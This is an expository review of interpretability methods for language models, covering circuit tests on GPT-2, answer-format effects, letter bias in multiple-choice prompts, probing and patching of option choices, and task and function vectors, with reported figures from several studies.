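One of the three tests Wang and colleagues ran on the circuit measured faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone matches the full model. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name prompts, and 87% of the logit difference remained. But all the feed-forward blocks kept running in this test, and the study did not explain what they do. The model could do without most of these blocks one at a time, but it failed when the researchers disabled every block after the first layer at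 once.

Completeness is the requirement that the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. If it does, removing the same heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the full model $M$ should do equal damage. With $F$ for the average logit difference, this gap should be small for every choice of $K$:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

The gap between the circuit and the model was small when the researchers removed random heads or a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the set of heads whose removal widened the gap most, adding one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete.

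Minimality requires every head in the circuit to have an effect. Each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, although for some heads this effect appeared only after other heads had been removed.

The researchers also tried a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. But the smaller circuit did much worse when they removed random heads or whole classes of heads. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

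### When the answer is a set of tokens

Some questions have many right answers, each of them one token long. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit token above 32 is a sensible continuation, so no single pair of tokens captures the decision. The researchers instead added up the probabilities $p_y$ of the years after the start year $s$ and subtracted those of the other years:

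$$\sum_{y>s} p_y - \sum_{y\le s} p_y$$

Over 10,000 prompts, this probability difference averaged 0.817. It cannot exceed the total probability of all the two-digit years, so the average answer-set mass was at least 0.817. A model that always answered "99" would also score well, so the researchers measured how much the probability rose from the year just before the start year to the year just after it. The rise averaged 6 percentage points.

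The corrupted prompts change the last two digits of the start year to 01. Almost any year is then a valid end, so a component that normally favours years after 1732 will also favour many wrong ones. Path patching identified seven attention heads and the last four feed-forward blocks. The heads bring the start year to the last position, where they raise the logit of "32" itself. The tenth and eleventh feed-forward blocks then raise the logits of later years, and the twelfth raises roughly the first fifty of them. The ten most important neurons in the eleventh block together produce a rough version of the comparison, though no single neuron there does it alone.

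The probability difference was still 0.727, 89.5% of the original, when everything outside the circuit received the corrupted prompt. It fell to −0.366 when the circuit received the corrupted prompt and everything else received the normal one.

These two studies gave unusually detailed accounts of how a language model reaches an answer, but they are early results on a model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Wang and colleagues briefly examined the next larger version, GPT-2 medium, and again found only a few heads with a large direct effect on the answer. Some of those heads did not attend to either name, so the mechanism may be different in the larger model.

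### Answers that the format leaves out

The single-token requirement skews the choice of answers towards common strings, because tokenisers tend to give frequent strings their own token and split rare ones. Wang and colleagues could use common English names but would have had to leave out many rarer or foreign ones. Their prompts therefore could not have shown whether GPT-2 uses a different method for names that are split into several tokens.

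The greater-than study had the opposite problem, because it needed years that split into two tokens. GPT-2 has single tokens for frequent years, such as 1700 and those of the twentieth century, so the token "17" followed by "00" never occurs in normal data. Hanna and colleagues had to exclude these years. Arithmetic studies face a similar restriction when they use only sums in which every number is one token.

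This selection is especially awkward in studies of word frequency. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues compared common and rare words in Pythia, a family of open models. Restricting the vocabulary to whole lowercase words left only 97 in the rarest group, so they had to exclude that group from the main analysis, which used 703 words from each of four more frequent groups.

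### Competition between wordings

Synonyms cause a different distortion, because they take probability from the listed answer. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. In one of their examples, GPT-3 is asked which North American nation has the most people. It gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gives "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A.", a less common name for the same country.

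Their correction divides an answer's probability after the question, $x$, by its probability after a short neutral text, $d$, such as "? the answer is:":

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid d)}$$

A rare wording has a low probability in both places, so it is no longer at a disadvantage. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information between question and answer within that domain. Across GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes, the correction had the best accuracy, or tied for best, on 62.5% to 86.7% of the datasets. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. It lowered accuracy on ARC Easy, another science test, from 73.5% to 63.3%, perhaps because many right answers there are stock phrases whose high probability is justified.

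To test whether competition was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed questions about causes and effects. They measured how likely "the bar closed" was after each possible cause, instead of comparing two endings for "The bar closed because". The scored words are then the same for both options, so no synonyms can compete. This raised the largest GPT-2's accuracy from 69.0% to 73.0% but lowered the largest GPT-3's from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed sentences are less natural, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, the test supports the explanation better for the smaller model than for the larger one.

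For two single-token answers $a$ and $b$, taking logarithms turns the correction into a subtraction of logit differences:

$$\log\frac{\text{score}(a)}{\text{score}(b)} = (z_a-z_b)_x - (z_a-z_b)_d$$

The last term does not depend on the question. It can change which answer scores higher, but it cancels when a researcher compares a clean and a corrupted prompt with the same two answers. A patching result based on the logit difference is therefore the same with or without the correction.

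Wiegreffe and colleagues measure this competition as the total probability that goes to unlisted synonyms of the listed answers. That total should be close to zero for first names, because "Mary" has few substitutes in the example sentence, but it could be large when the answer is an adjective.

### Templates with a shortcut

A model can also complete a template correctly by a rule other than the one the researcher had in mind. In Wang and colleagues' prompts, the person who receives the object is always the one named only once. The circuit they found relies on this, so they added a sentence that names the recipient again, such as "Mary had a good day" in a prompt where John gives Mary a bottle of milk. The model then favoured the wrong name in 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the extra sentence named the giver instead, the model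 favoured the wrong name in only 0.4% of prompts, so the added length did not cause the errors.

The model still favoured the right name in more than three quarters of the altered prompts, so it must have some other source of information, which the researchers had no reason to look for when using the original templates. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit, which is a good reason to try such prompts before searching for a circuit.

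Hanna and colleagues found a clearer failure when they changed the wording of their template. The circuit recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" and 88.9% on price ranges. But GPT-2 used the same circuit for "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", and predicted years after 1732 when it should have predicted earlier ones. For "1732 is smaller than 17", which calls for a larger number, it did not use the circuit and repeated "32". The circuit explains how GPT-2 completes certain sentences about ranges, but it is not a general mechanism for comparing numbers.

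### One set of templates and several mechanisms

The standard way to find a circuit is to score each connection on many prompts, average the scores, and keep the connections with the highest averages. This produces one circuit even when the model handles some prompts differently from others. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens in that case in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*.

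One experiment deliberately mixed prompts from two unrelated tasks, addition, such as "10 + 50 =", and entity binding, which asks what a container holds. One entity-binding prompt puts a key in box D and a rose in box C, then ends with "Box D contains the". Each circuit kept the top 5% of connections in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Faithfulness was measured on a scale where 0 means that the circuit does no better than having no circuit and 1 means that it matches the full model. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, while the entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. The circuit from the mixed prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its connections, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the entity-binding circuit, and 28% from both. A researcher could not have told from its faithfulness scores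 that it combined two mechanisms.

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, complexity or kind of words. The indirect-object variants included sentences with three people and others with single letters in place of names. For each pair of variants, they found a circuit for each and tested it on the other, in up to three models: GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They counted a transfer as failed if the transferred circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise.

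| Task | Both directions worked | One direction worked | Neither worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some failures were large. In Qwen, a circuit for questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

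The researchers propose grouping the prompts by which connections matter for each, then finding a circuit for every group. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, the grouping largely separated the two variants, and in four of those pairs the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants. For the other pairs, the grouping revealed no more structure than a random split. The researchers also specified the number of groups in these tests, which someone with a new dataset would not know.

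Bayat Makou and colleagues warn against the opposite error of taking different circuits as evidence of different mechanisms. Their prompts contained five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again, so the correct next word was the target. The task was the same in all five conditions, but the words came from one of four frequency groups or from a mixture of them. They ran an automated circuit search three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

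Circuits from different frequency groups overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same group, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. To test whether the models treated common and rare words differently, the researchers started with the core of connections shared by all five conditions and added those found in only one. The added connections improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from, so they were largely not specific to the words used to find them. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three conditions were enough to close 99% of the gap between the shared core and the full circuits.

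A test that never finds a difference would give the same result, so the researchers also trained small models to follow two different rules depending on a cue. In those models, the method found circuits that differed in function. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement, with a noun of the opposite number between subject and verb, gave the same result as the copying task.

Their results also affect how to read older faithfulness scores. They note that most studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those the search did not select. For the core shared by all conditions, this raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections.

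The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only which words appeared, while Rai and colleagues mostly changed the structure of the prompt or the position of the answer. On the repeated-sequence task, the one most like copying, Rai and colleagues also found that every circuit transferred in both directions. Both groups treat transfer as better evidence than overlap. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from two searches on the same kind of prompt overlapped by only 0.385 on average, less than the 0.45 that Rai and colleagues report for variants whose circuits failed to transfer in either direction. These numbers aren't directly comparable because the search methods differed, but low overlap alone is weak evidence that two circuits work differently.

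They do differ on the 86 pairs in which only one direction worked. Rai and colleagues count these as evidence of diversity, though they acknowledge that one mechanism may include the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the less frequent words reached 92.1% accuracy on the more frequent words, but circuits from the more frequent words reached only 71.7% on the less frequent ones. They attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for less frequent words, not to a separate mechanism. That explanation does not directly apply to the results of Rai and colleagues, who compared circuits of equal size. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are much stronger evidence of separate mechanisms, but they are only 5% of the total.

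For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues tested seven pairs of variants. Six transferred in only one direction, and one transferred in neither. Wang and colleagues derived their circuit from sentences in which one of two named people gives or says something to the other. Separate tests are needed to determine whether the circuit also explains a sentence with three people or one in the passive.

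## Multiple-choice prompts

In a multiple-choice prompt, the model answers with a letter, so each option can be any length, unlike the one-token answers in sentence-completion prompts. For example, option C in one MMLU question about Marx is "a socialist revolution removed the need for capitalist ideology", and a researcher can score all nine words with the logit of "C". Using letters also avoids splitting probability among different wordings of the same answer, because each option has only one letter.

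Multiple-choice prompts add a step called symbol binding, in which the model links its chosen option to a letter. A wrong letter may therefore mean that the model failed to identify the right answer, or that it identified the answer but gave the wrong letter. Yes/no questions and rating scales also use tokens that stand for an answer, although "yes" keeps more of its usual meaning than "B" does.

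### Knowing the answer and naming its letter

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues scored three sizes of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, on MMLU by letter and by the text of the options. The 7-billion-parameter version got 26% by letter, about chance, and 32% by text. The 70-billion-parameter version got 68% by letter and 65% by text. On an artificial task that required no facts, only the largest version beat chance. The 7-billion-parameter version seems to have had some of the knowledge but been unable to express it as a letter.

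Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, isolated this ability with questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four lettered colours. Every model they tested could write "yellow" when there were no options, so errors with the options had to come from the format. They also tested saved versions of Olmo 7B, an open model, from different points in its training. Between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, its accuracy on the colour task rose from near chance to almost 100%, but it still did poorly on harder multiple-choice tests.

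Answering multiple-choice prompts no longer requires a large model. A Qwen 2.5 model with half a billion parameters scored 100% on a similar colour task in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). GPT-2 small scored 6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing letters, presumably because it usually wrote something else. GPT-2 small is therefore of little use for studying this format, although the best-known sentence-completion circuits come from it.

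### Scoring letters and scoring wordings

Instead of asking the model for a letter, researchers can leave the options out of the prompt and measure how likely the model is to write each one after the question. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Models Know Models Best*, using 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families. For the second method, which they call cloze scoring, they divided each option's log-likelihood by its number of tokens so that long options were not at a disadvantage. The table gives average accuracy without worked examples in the prompt.

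| Test | Letters (%) | Cloze (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 89.1 | 62.6 | +26.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 77.8 | 41.5 | +36.3 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 63.6 | 40.1 | +23.5 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 73.5 | 43.9 | +29.6 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 69.4 | 39.7 | +29.7 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a story) | 34.4 | 70.8 | −36.4 |
| PIQA (completing a practical task) | 60.3 | 78.0 | −17.8 |
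| WinoGrande (filling a gap) | 58.1 | 65.6 | −7.5 |

Nearly all the models did better with letters on questions that call for a comparison, such as those beginning "Which of the following", and better with cloze scoring on tasks that involve continuing a text, as models do in training. Up to ten worked examples narrowed the gap but often did not close it. A classifier trained on the models' own results reliably raised accuracy by choosing the format for each question, but handwritten rules did not, so the wording of a question is an imperfect guide to the better format.

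These differences reflect more than symbol binding, because the lettered prompts also show the model all the options before it answers, while the cloze prompts show none. Having the options in the prompt may account for a large part of the advantage on MMLU, but testing this would require a third version that lists them without letters. The HellaSwag result is easier to interpret. The models had more information in the lettered version but still scored only 9 points above chance, so the format hid a preference that they clearly had. In most of these models, a researcher using lettered prompts to look for the mechanism of story completion would be studying a failure to use letters.

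### Letter and order bias

Models also favour some letters regardless of the question. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on MMLU and two other benchmarks. On 1,000 MMLU questions with equal numbers of correct answers at A, B, C and D, Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured C, choosing it 32.3% of the time.

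Moving every right answer to one letter changed accuracy accordingly:

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

These models are old, and the bias differed even between models of one family trained on the same data, so the numbers can't be carried over to a current model.

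A preference for A could be a preference for the token "A" or for whichever option comes first. Zheng and colleagues tested this by shuffling the letters, so that the first option might be D, and then by removing them. They calculated accuracy separately for questions whose right answer was A, B, C or D, and used the standard deviation of the four accuracies to measure bias. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, this was 5.5 points with normal letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, which suggests that most of the bias came from the letters. Other models, including Llama-30B and Falcon-40B, still had a clear preference for certain positions in the list. For the open models, removing the letters also meant scoring the options by their wording, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the letters.

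Zheng and colleagues also tried telling GPT-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order, which did not help. Their remedy assumes that the observed probability of letter $i$ is proportional to a bias towards that letter multiplied by the model's belief in the option it labels:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(i) \propto P_{\text{bias}}(i)\times P_{\text{belief}}(\text{option at } i)$$

PriDe estimates a model's bias toward particular option letters from a small share of the questions, for example 5%. It asks each four-option question four times, shifting the options by one place each time so that every option appears once under every letter. Averaging $\log P_{\text{observed}}(i)$ over the four versions makes the model's beliefs about the options contribute equally to each letter, so any remaining difference between letters is bias. PriDe averages this bias over the sampled questions, then divides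 the probabilities on all the other questions by it.

Suppose a question has two options, and "B" leads "A" by 1 logit when Canberra is option B, while "A" leads "B" by 3 when Canberra is option A. The model's preference for Canberra is then 2 logits and its bias toward the letter A is 1. A constant bias cancels, as the correction for competing wordings does, when a researcher compares clean and corrupted prompts with the same two letters. The bias can still distort a search for components. If most of the right answers are A, a head that always promotes "A" will appear to help the model answer correctly.

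### Correct-letter heads in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues found several attention heads in Chinchilla 70B that don't respond to the question, along with others that do. They used six MMLU subjects in which the model does well and ended each prompt with "Answer: (" so the next token would be a bare letter. They applied direct logit attribution to each of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 80 feed-forward blocks, then subtracted each component's average effect on all four letters from its effect on the right letter.

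Together, 32 heads and 13 feed-forward blocks accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Copying the outputs of all 45 from a run on one question into a run on another recovered most of the model's performance on the first question. The researchers sorted the heads into four rough groups. Some attended mostly to one fixed letter, some attended to all four letters about equally, and some appeared to amplify information already at the last position. The fourth group, the correct-letter heads, attended from the last position to the letter of the correct option and raised that letter's logit.

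Each letter comes before the option it labels, so the state at "(B)" can't contain a judgement of option B's text, though it can contain judgements of earlier options. The correct-letter heads therefore probably need to receive the choice from elsewhere. Another head, in layer 24, attended from the last position to the text of the right option and supplied information that the correct-letter heads used to find the letter. Patching this head had a large total effect on the answer. Most of that effect passed through the correct-letter heads, so direct logit attribution alone understated the head's importance.

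Lieberum and colleagues then asked what information the correct-letter heads use to pick out the right letter. A head computes a query at the position that receives information and a key at each position it can attend to, and its attention depends on how well they match. For the correct-letter heads, the researchers could reduce the queries and keys to three dimensions without loss of performance on ordinary questions. The keys for A, B, C and D formed four tight clusters, and the queries pointed towards the cluster for the right letter. The researchers guessed that these dimensions encoded "Nth item in a list", which should work for any set of labels.

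They tested this by changing the prompts. Removing the opening sentence made little difference, as did replacing the line breaks between options with full stops or semicolons. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the digits 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly at the task, and the correct-letter heads did not seem to contribute. The heads thus use something like an option's place in the list, but also something specific to the familiar letters.

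### Unfamiliar letters

Wiegreffe and colleagues examined how models handle such labels on MMLU, HellaSwag and the colour task. They used instruction-tuned versions of Olmo 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. They patched the state at the last position, one layer at a time, between prompts that had the same question but listed the correct answer under different letters.

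In Olmo, the answer changed to the other prompt's letter at layer 24 of 32, on both HellaSwag and the colour task. A single attention head accounted for this effect. In the logit lens, the letter's score rose most at layers 26 and 29, so the state determined the answer a few layers before the lens showed it. Attention produced nearly all of the difference in score between the right letter and the others, through one to four heads per layer. The feed-forward blocks mostly raised all four letters' scores together.

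With the labels Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's middle layers gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, even though these letters were not labels in the prompt, then switched abruptly to the correct unusual letter at layer 29. The Qwen model showed the same pattern, with the switch at layer 23. The labels 1 to 4 did not produce this pattern. In Olmo, patching from a prompt with unusual letters produced the new letter decisively only from layer 29, five layers later than with ordinary letters.

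Wiegreffe and colleagues also patched from a prompt with options labeled A to D into one with options labeled 1 to 4, keeping the correct option in the same position. The important layer was then 29 instead of 24. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the option's position in the list and layer 29 the symbol at that position. That would also explain the detour, if the model first turns "second option" into the usual "B" and only later into the letter used in the prompt.

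### An option's position and its letter

Mueller and colleagues tested this order of events directly. In their hypothesis, the model first computes the position of the right option, as a number from 1 to 4, and then looks up the letter at that position. To tell the two apart, they paired prompts that differed in both. The capital-city question shows how this works:

- The original prompt lists (A) Sydney and (B) Canberra, so the right answer is "B".
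- The second prompt lists (Q) Canberra and (Z) Sydney, so the right answer is "Q".
- If a state copied from the second prompt carries the position, the model should look up the first option in the original prompt and answer "A".
- If the copied state carries the letter, the model should answer "Q".

Since a state may contain both the position and the letter, the researchers also used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which part of a state to copy to get the predicted answer. They counted how often the patched model gave that answer. On the colour task, the best layer for the position scored 91% to 100% in three models, and the best layer for the letter scored 95% to 100%. On ARC-Easy, the science test, two models scored 84% and 88% for the position and 94% and 99% for the letter. Copying the whole state isolated the position less well, scoring 68% in Llama 3.1 8B on the colour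 task.

This is good evidence that a model can represent the position separately from the letter, and that both affect its answer. It is weaker evidence that the model always works this way, because the method learns from the answers that the hypothesis predicts, and the tests left out questions that the model got wrong. The scores also average over pairs in which only the position changed, and the two hypotheses predict the same answer for those pairs. The hypothesis treats the step from question to position as a lookup table, so it does not explain how the model chooses.

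Results from a simpler task suggest the same order of events. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) examined heads that match an item with its partner in a short list of pairs. It presented each problem twice, with the same words but the pairs in the opposite order. First-stage heads responded to which pair was involved rather than to the word itself, while second-stage heads also carried information about the word.

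### When the choice becomes readable

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) looked for the choice earlier in the prompt. The study tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers) on 2,365 four-option questions from ARC-Easy and 100 colour questions. The colour questions were reworded as "This object is white. What color is this object?" so that knowledge about particular objects could not help. Each option was on its own line, and the prompt ended with "Answer: (".

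The line break after each option is a natural place to look, because it is the first position after the option's full text. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) cites earlier work that found heads attending to the line break after the right option. Wong and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers that take an internal state as input) at the line breaks to predict whether the option just before was right. The probes were weak in early layers and became accurate in the middle of the network. Without further training, probes trained on ARC-Easy then picked the right colour every time in layers 12 to 27 of Llama and 20 to 35 of Qwen.

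A second set of probes used the states at the line break after the last option and at the tokens of "Answer: (" to predict which of the four options had won. At the line break, the probes could identify the winner in the middle layers, before the model reached the word "Answer". At the answer tokens, accuracy was low until the later layers, where it rose sharply.

In normal prompts, the second option is always B, so these probes could have been reading either the position or the letter. To find out, the researchers shuffled the letters, left the texts in order, and tested the same probes without retraining them. At the line break, the probes could not predict the right letter from any layer, but in the middle layers they still predicted the right option's position. Near the end of the prompt, the probes in the late layers predicted the new letter almost perfectly and no longer predicted the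 position. The right option's position is therefore readable as soon as the model has seen all the options, while its letter becomes readable only shortly before the answer.

### Where patching is weaker than the probes

A probe can read information that the model never uses, so Wong and colleagues also ran patching experiments. At the line breaks, they copied either the whole state or only its component along the direction $w$ that the first probe had learned for "this option is right":

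$$r_{\text{patched}} = r_{\text{corrupted}} + \big(w\cdot r_{\text{clean}} - w\cdot r_{\text{corrupted}}\big)\,w$$

The corrupted prompt swapped either the letters or the texts of two options. The researchers could then match each saved state to a position in the corrupted prompt by text or by letter. Suppose the clean prompt has "(A) white" and "(B) grey", and the corrupted one has "(B) white" and "(A) grey". Matching by text copies the state after "(A) white" to the end of "(B) white", and matching by letter copies it to the end of "(A) grey". The table shows how much of the clean answer's logit was recovered.

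| Swapped | Matched by | Llama, probe direction | Llama, whole state | Qwen, probe direction | Qwen, whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Text | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Letters | Letter | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Texts | Text | −0.28 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Texts | Letter | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

Copying only the probe direction worked when the options were matched by letter and failed when they were matched by text. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction is tied to the letter. A simpler explanation is that the patch has little to change when options are matched by text, because "white" is the right answer in both prompts and the direction already has nearly the right value. Matching by letter marks "grey" as right and "white" as wrong, so the model shifts towards the letter of "grey". On this reading, the experiment shows that the model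 uses the mark at the end of each option, more strongly in Llama than in Qwen, but doesn't show that the mark depends on the letter.

The whole-state results complicate the account that the model works out the letter late. When the letters are swapped and the options match by text, the two prompts differ only in their letters. Copying the states at the line breaks still restored the clean answer, fully in Llama and by about three quarters in Qwen. Those states must therefore contain information about each option's letter that the model can use. The later step may fetch the winning option's letter from those states.

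The weakest patching result was for the winner itself. Copying the part of the state that the second set of probes used to distinguish the four options had almost no effect on the answer at the line break after the last option, where the winner was readable, or at the word "Answer". The effect rose sharply only at the final open bracket, where recovery exceeded 1.

Later heads may read the mark on each option separately, in which case changing a summary of the winner would make no difference. The probes may also have missed the part of the state that the model uses. Either way, the claim that the model has selected one option before it reaches "Answer" rests mainly on the probes. There is stronger evidence that it has evaluated the individual options by then. Both models are fairly small, and the study used one prompt layout, so the positions may differ in larger models or other layouts.

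A study that patches only the last position can mistake the layer where a choice arrives for the layer where it is made. In Olmo, for example, layer 24 may only be where a choice made earlier in the prompt reaches the last position, as the effect of the verb did in Gong and colleagues' tool-calling prompts. Such a study can correctly explain how the model outputs the letter but miss how it chose the option. Patching the ends of the options as well takes more runs, but it is the obvious way to avoid this mistake.

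### What permuting the letters can separate

In an ordinary list, the right option's letter, position and text are easy to confuse. Swapping the letters changes only its letter, and other changes to the same question separate its position from its text.

| Prompt | Right letter | Right position | Right text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (A) Sydney (B) Canberra | B | Second | Canberra |
| Letters swapped: (B) Sydney (A) Canberra | A | Second | Canberra |
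| Texts swapped: (A) Canberra (B) Sydney | A | First | Canberra |
| Whole options swapped: (B) Canberra (A) Sydney | B | First | Canberra |
| Original options, but asking for the largest city | A | First | Sydney |

If a component's output follows the new letter after the letters are swapped, the component is involved in naming the answer. If its output stays the same, it may represent either the option's position or its text, and swapping whole options, with each letter and its text moving together, can tell these apart. The four-way probes of Wong and colleagues avoid this ambiguity because they sort many different questions into four positions, and no particular text could identify a position across all of them.

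Permuting the letters can't show whether a signal represents the right answer or something that accompanies it. In the colour task, whatever the letters, the right option is also the only one whose colour appears in the question, so Wong and colleagues trained their probes on science questions. The last row of the table changes the question, which moves the right answer but leaves the list of options unchanged, so it is a useful test of whether a component follows the choice.

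Changing the answer letters can also alter the process under study. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, shuffling the letters A to D lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on MMLU from 67.2% to 63.9%, and the unusual letters made Olmo take a less direct route to its answer. If a component stops working after such a change, it may have been tied to the old letters, or the model may have handled the unfamiliar list differently.

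## Prompts that set the answer form by example

The prompt "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" contains no instruction, but a capable language model will usually continue it with " slow". The two examples show that the task is to give opposites and that each answer is one word. They also make the final arrow the read-out position, because each earlier answer comes directly after an arrow. Models learn during training to continue patterns, so the format works even with base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Researchers use the term "in-context learning" for this ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

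The format also allows a pair of prompts that differ only in the task. In "hot → warm, big → large, fast →", the query is still "fast", but the examples are synonyms, so a good answer is " quick" instead of " slow". Activation patching between the two prompts can therefore trace the information the model gets from the examples, with " slow" and " quick" as the competing answers.

### Task vectors

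The final arrow is the same token in every task, so anything task-specific in its state must come from the rest of the prompt. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether this one state could replace the examples. For the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the answer is "Yellow", their method works as follows:

1. The researcher replaces "Corn" with a dummy query, "Plum", runs the prompt, and saves the state at the final arrow after a middle layer. This state is the task vector.
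2. The researcher runs "Corn →" without any examples and overwrites the arrow's state at the same layer with the task vector.
3. The later layers can attend to "Corn" but not to the examples, so if the model answers "Yellow", the vector must have supplied the rule.

The dummy query ensures that the vector can't already contain the answer for corn. Across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples. Without examples or a vector, they reached only 10% to 20%. All the answers were single tokens.

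A model might still use the examples directly when it has them. To check this, Hendel and colleagues gave the model examples of one task and inserted the vector from another. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector came from a task with "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, the model's output matched the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time.

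### Function vectors

In the same month, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, identified attention heads that carry information about the task to the last position in the prompt. They shuffled the example outputs, as in "hot → small, big → cold, fast →", which makes the right answer less likely. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. GPT-J, a base model with six billion parameters, has 448 heads, and they kept the ten with the largest average effect across tasks. These heads attended mainly to the example outputs.

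The function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of the average outputs $\bar o_k^{\,t}$ of the chosen heads $\mathcal{A}$ at the last position:

$$v_t = \sum_{k\in\mathcal{A}} \bar o_k^{\,t}$$

Todd and colleagues add the vector to the residual stream at the last position, about a third of the way through the network's layers, whereas Hendel and colleagues overwrite a state. The table gives average percentage accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation into French. It covers only queries that the model answers correctly after ten intact examples, so accuracy with those examples would be 100%.

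| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples and vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Even when the prompt called a word "a synonym for" something, GPT-J with the antonym vector gave the word's opposite within five tokens 53% of the time, compared with 2% without the vector.

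A function vector seems to do more than make a set of likely answers more probable. When Todd and colleagues applied the logit lens to the vectors, the one for capitals gave words such as " Moscow" and " Paris", but the one for French gave nonsense. They then built new vectors that matched the top 100 words of the originals. On antonyms, the rebuilt vector scored 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original, so the top words don't explain most of its effect.

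### Later tests on more models

These early results came from a few models, most of which are now old. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tried both kinds of vector, and a third method for influencing outputs, on up to 36 models from 14 families. Success varied widely between families, and many models showed no improvement even after a search for the best settings. These recipes therefore can't be relied on to find a model's internal representation of a task, though the model may still have one when they fail. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors did not work without examples on Gemma 3 models. On models where they did work, they were mostly effective only when taken at the colon before an answer, which supports the original studies' choice of position.

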